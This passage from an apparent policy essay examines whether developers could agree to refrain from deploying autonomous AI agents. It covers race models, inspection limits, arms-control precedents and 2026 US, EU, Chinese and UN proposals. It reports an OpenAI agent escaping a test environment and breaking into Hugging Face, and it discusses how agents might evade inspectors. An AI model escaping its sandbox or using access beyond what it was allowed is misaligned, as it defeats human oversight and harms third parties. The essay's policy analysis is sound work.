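Beliefs about the danger vary widely. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Amodei said last year that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". If two deployers contributed equally to that risk, q would be about 13%, well within the range where deploying is always the better choice. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world a "hoax", which would put q near zero. For both developers to hold back, both must think the danger is high. A developer that puts q at 60% will hold back, but a rival that puts it at 5% will deploy anyway.

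The thresholds depend on the size of the gain and loss. The lower one is a/(1 + a) and the upper one is b. If reading knowledge out of models worked so well that a and b both fell to 0.25, the thresholds would drop to 20% and 25%. Better tools for reading out knowledge would therefore make a pact easier to keep, because a developer would lose less if its rival cheated. The game leaves out the prosperity that agents might bring to everybody, and including it would make holding back less attractive.

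Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation is easier when the same players meet repeatedly, because a player who cheats can expect retaliation. They add that very fast AI progress could make the race more like a single round. If a developer who cheated could get far enough ahead in six months, the others might never have a chance to retaliate.

### When developers choose how careful to be

Real developers can also be more or less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability matters more to winning than skimping on safety does. The teams' enmity, e, runs from 0, when they don't care who wins, to 1, when they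 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself, they all settle on

s = μ/(en),

or on complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, the danger disappears altogether.

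If two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Inspectors under an agreement could therefore speed up the race if they report how good each side's models are. They should report only whether each side is keeping the rules.

In the model, the first to finish takes everything, which probably isn't quite true of AI. But it explains why a pact is easier to reach among a few friendly laboratories than among many hostile ones. Those few laboratories would still face competition from everyone outside the pact.

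Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also want to be first, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. A penalty could do the same in the two-player game. If q is 5%, a developer that breaks the pact alone scores 1.425 on average, a gain of 0.425 from cheating. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, a penalty of about 0.47 is enough to deter it. If they catch only one in ten, the penalty has to be 4.25, which no court could collect because it is more than four times everything the developer had to begin with.

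### What inspectors would have to see

Inspectors enforcing a ban on agents would have to find out how people use a model, which they can't tell from the model itself. The same weights that an interpretability researcher studies can run as an agent with only a little extra software. Good agents usually need further training too, but an inspector who finds only a model without that training can't rule out a trained copy on another server.

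Outsiders have particular difficulty detecting agents that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew whose agent was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. If the victim of an attack couldn't immediately tell where the agent came from, outsiders are unlikely to notice one that only writes code inside its own company.

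Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that regulators are in a weaker position with AI than with cars or medicines, which they can judge by testing the finished product. Nobody fully understands how a large network works, and the companies keep their data and training methods secret, so regulators would need access to information inside the companies. Even then, Hadfield and Koh warn, companies might manipulate what they share, much as banks have gamed the stress tests that measure whether they could survive a crisis.

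A government could limit agents at four points, each of which gives inspectors something different to look at.

| Limit on | What inspectors could check | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Code, records and the tasks a model practised on | Train in secret, or copy somebody else's agent |
| Computing power | Chips, electricity use and large data centres | Use more efficient methods or many small sites |
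| Deployment | Products on sale and their customers | Keep the agents for internal use |
| Legal permission to act | Contracts, licences and bank accounts | Act in a person's name, or do work that needs no permission |

Limits on computing power are the easiest to check, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. But the same chips can train both predictors and agents, so a cap would apply to both. It could hold back microscope AI more than agents, because readable models need much more computing power.

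Limits on training come closer to the right distinction. A government could allow next-word prediction and forbid reinforcement learning on long tasks. Inspectors might detect the forbidden training by how much text the model generates, but answering customers' questions also generates a lot of text, so they would probably need to see the training records as well.

Requiring legal permission is a more promising way to control agents that deal with the public. Hadfield and Koh suggest that every agent that makes contracts be registered to an identified person or company, who would be responsible for what it does. They also discuss licences for agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, and approved platforms on which others can monitor agents. A bank could refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, just as it refuses a customer without identification. But this wouldn't stop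 an agent that improves its developer's next model, because that agent doesn't need a bank account. Agents would also be hardest for inspectors to detect in AI research, where they give a developer its most important advantage.

### One ban that held and one that didn't

Countries have tried to give up powerful technologies before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They largely kept their word, although some later underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders. (France and China didn't sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980.)

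Cheating would have been hard to hide. An American aircraft had detected the first Soviet bomb in 1949 by collecting its debris over the Pacific. Both superpowers also had little reason to cheat, because the treaty let them test underground, which they did hundreds of times. Underground tests were left out partly because the two sides couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

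The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but it set up no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that was supposed to make vaccines and other civilian products (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012).

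In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Western governments learned how big the Soviet bioweapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, they were in the stag hunt's bad outcome, where each side cheats because it expects the other to.

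A ban on agents looks more like the germ weapons treaty than the test ban. An AI laboratory has legitimate uses for the equipment that runs agents, just as a vaccine plant has for equipment that could make germ weapons, and a few servers can run many agents. There is also more to gain from cheating, because agents write software and run experiments every day, while germ weapons are useful only in a war, if then. But training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, and employees of AI companies can speak to journalists without having to defect. A treaty would work best if, like the test ban, it forbade something visible and left a tolerable substitute.

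### Proposals to limit autonomy

The best-known proposal for developing tools instead of autonomous AI is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. It argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system. It would let developers keep building systems with only one or two of these properties, such as a self-driving car or a program that predicts protein structures, under safety rules that get stricter as the risk increases.

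Aguirre proposes capping training at 10²⁷ operations and running speed at 10²⁰ operations per second to keep developers from combining all three properties. Developers of systems that do combine them would also face strict liability, so victims could claim damages without proving carelessness.

A cap on computation would restrict developers less as methods improve. If costs fell fourfold a year, the rate Amodei described in 2025, a developer could do as much with 10²⁷ operations after two years as it could previously have done with 16 times as many. Regulators could respond by repeatedly lowering the cap. A company could also sell a clever, general predictor as a tool and leave its customers to add the autonomy. Liability would partly discourage this, because a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to make such changes difficult. But it wouldn't discourage companies from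 using agents internally without hurting anyone, and those are the agents that would leave a restrained developer behind.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) go straight to autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the bottom, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the top, the model writes and runs new code of its own. They argue that the risks to people grow with each step and that developers should stop short of the last one. They recall a night in 1980 when American warning systems falsely reported thousands of incoming Soviet missiles, and people prevented a disaster by checking other sources. (All four worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agent broke into the following year.)

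This proposal is easier to understand than a limit on computing, but coding agents already write and run their own programs, so a strict reading would ban some of the most popular AI products. A looser reading would let agents run code if a person had to approve important actions. But people who approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them, as the American drone programme suggests. Defenders can reply that an agent that has to stop and ask is still easier to interrupt than one that doesn't. Even so, a rival with semi-autonomous agents would be far ahead of a developer that had none.

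The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticized, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and accept monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or the rules harder to enforce.

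The limit is very low, probably about a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Critics can fairly say that governments won't give up so much over a danger that many of them doubt, and that somebody will hide a few hundred chips. The reply is that the cap leaves a wide margin for error, since a cheat with a few hundred hidden chips would still need a long time to match the models that companies train today.

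The treaty would not limit autonomy as such. People could keep using existing models, including agents, but nobody could train a large new predictor to read knowledge from. Smaller scientific models would still be allowed. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, by a common rule of thumb. For Pleiades, the DNA model behind the Alzheimer's test, that comes to about 8 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of the limit. Biologists could therefore continue, under monitoring, with the kind of microscope AI that has worked best so far, and no rival could overtake them with a much larger model.

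### Could companies agree among themselves?

An agreement between companies would be quicker than a treaty. In September 2026 the leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. Companies are asked to make sure their models don't break into other systems, but not to use fewer agents. Each company finds its own auditor, and there is no common method of testing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire those auditors by December 31.

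Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with an organisation in which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. The nuclear scheme has done better, possibly because a government regulator can punish operators who ignore it. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Senator Adam Schiff made a similar point about AI in October, saying that companies that put safety first risk falling behind, which makes voluntary restraint "difficult to sustain".

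Anthropic hopes to get round this by setting an example that others feel pressure to follow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that the company has to stay near the front of the race to have that influence, which encourages others to race too. A restrained developer would avoid that problem, but rivals might not care much about the example of a company that no longer competed with them.

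A firmer private agreement could be illegal, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to publish guidance.

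Askell and colleagues argue that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. That works for sharing test results or security advice. A pact against agents is much harder to defend under antitrust law, because the companies would be agreeing to withhold their most valuable product from customers who want it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that this did not justify restricting competition.

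Any company can still give up agents on its own and say so publicly. Companies can also ask the government to restrict every company's use of agents, and obeying the resulting law would not be a conspiracy. Legislation is therefore a legally safer way to ban agents than an agreement between companies, and the only way likely to come with inspectors and penalties.

### The American bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, the strongest. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Regulators could limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues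 say would in effect let regulators ban fully automated AI research.

Of the three proposals, this one would help a restrained developer most, because it could slow rivals' AI research. But a rival could meet the oversight requirement by having people supervise its agents, as Drexler recommends, and the agents would still do most of the work. The proposal's sponsors also want civil penalties for companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

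The other two would do less to limit agents. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but a laboratory could presumably keep using an unapproved agent internally. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up independent evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), did cover dangers before release, because its definition of catastrophic risk included risks from developing or storing a model. The threshold was more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

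Several narrower bills mention agents or might affect them:

- The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, is about agents specifically. It would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking them and checking who built them. WLRN's description includes no limit on how many agents a company may use or what they may do.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The agent that broke into Hugging Face used an unreleased model during a test, so the bill might not have applied to the very incident that its sponsors cite.
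- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government track how well AI can develop new AI. Its sponsors, in a press release from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, present it as a response to more than 1,300 employees of AI companies who asked for tools to pace automated AI research.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want to ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This could stop the most capable agents, but it could also stop the most capable predictors, while leaving weaker agents alone.

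In the outline he published on November 30, Amodei also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. That would narrow a restrained developer's disadvantage only slightly, because its rivals could use their older agents during the wait.

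None of these proposals is law, and the president opposes binding rules. His executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that agencies can't use the order to require licences. AP expects Democrats to have more influence when they take control of Congress in January, but they would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

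California might act sooner. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin describes recommendations that would let the state order a shutdown and cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI. The cap comes closer than any of the federal bills to what a restrained developer needs, because it applies inside companies and targets the work that matters most. Inspectors would have to distinguish agents' research from other computing in the same data centre, which may be difficult without the company's records. The legislature returns on December 7, and a court could strike down any law it passes.

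Wiblin thinks AI could begin to do essentially all the work of developing its successors by the summer of 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until the summer of 2028.

### Europe, China and the United Nations

European law restricts some of what agents may do but does not ban them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can supervise them, ignore their output and stop them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission had proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act also requires developers of the largest general models to assess and reduce serious risks. It mostly exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it would largely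 not apply to a laboratory's own research agents.

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, comes closer to a ban on machines acting alone. A company may not leave a decision that seriously affects someone, such as refusing a loan, entirely to a computer unless an exception such as consent applies. The person refused has a reason to complain, so regulators don't have to find every violation themselves, but nobody has a similar reason to complain about an agent that writes code for its owner.

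Chinese policy encourages the use of agents. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and other intelligent devices by 2027, and 90% by 2030. China's 2023 rules on generative AI make providers responsible for the content their services produce, but they exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The rules therefore don't restrict how a Chinese laboratory uses agents internally.

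International declarations are vaguer still. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to warn one another about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company could keep every promise in the text and still deploy as many agents as it liked.

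Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The appeal itself sets no limits on agents. Negotiators could add them to the framework, but they would need agreement from the Chinese government, which wants agents almost everywhere by 2030, and from the American president, who thinks the danger is a hoax. Guterres wants the framework agreed by November 2027, a few months after the summer that worries Wiblin.
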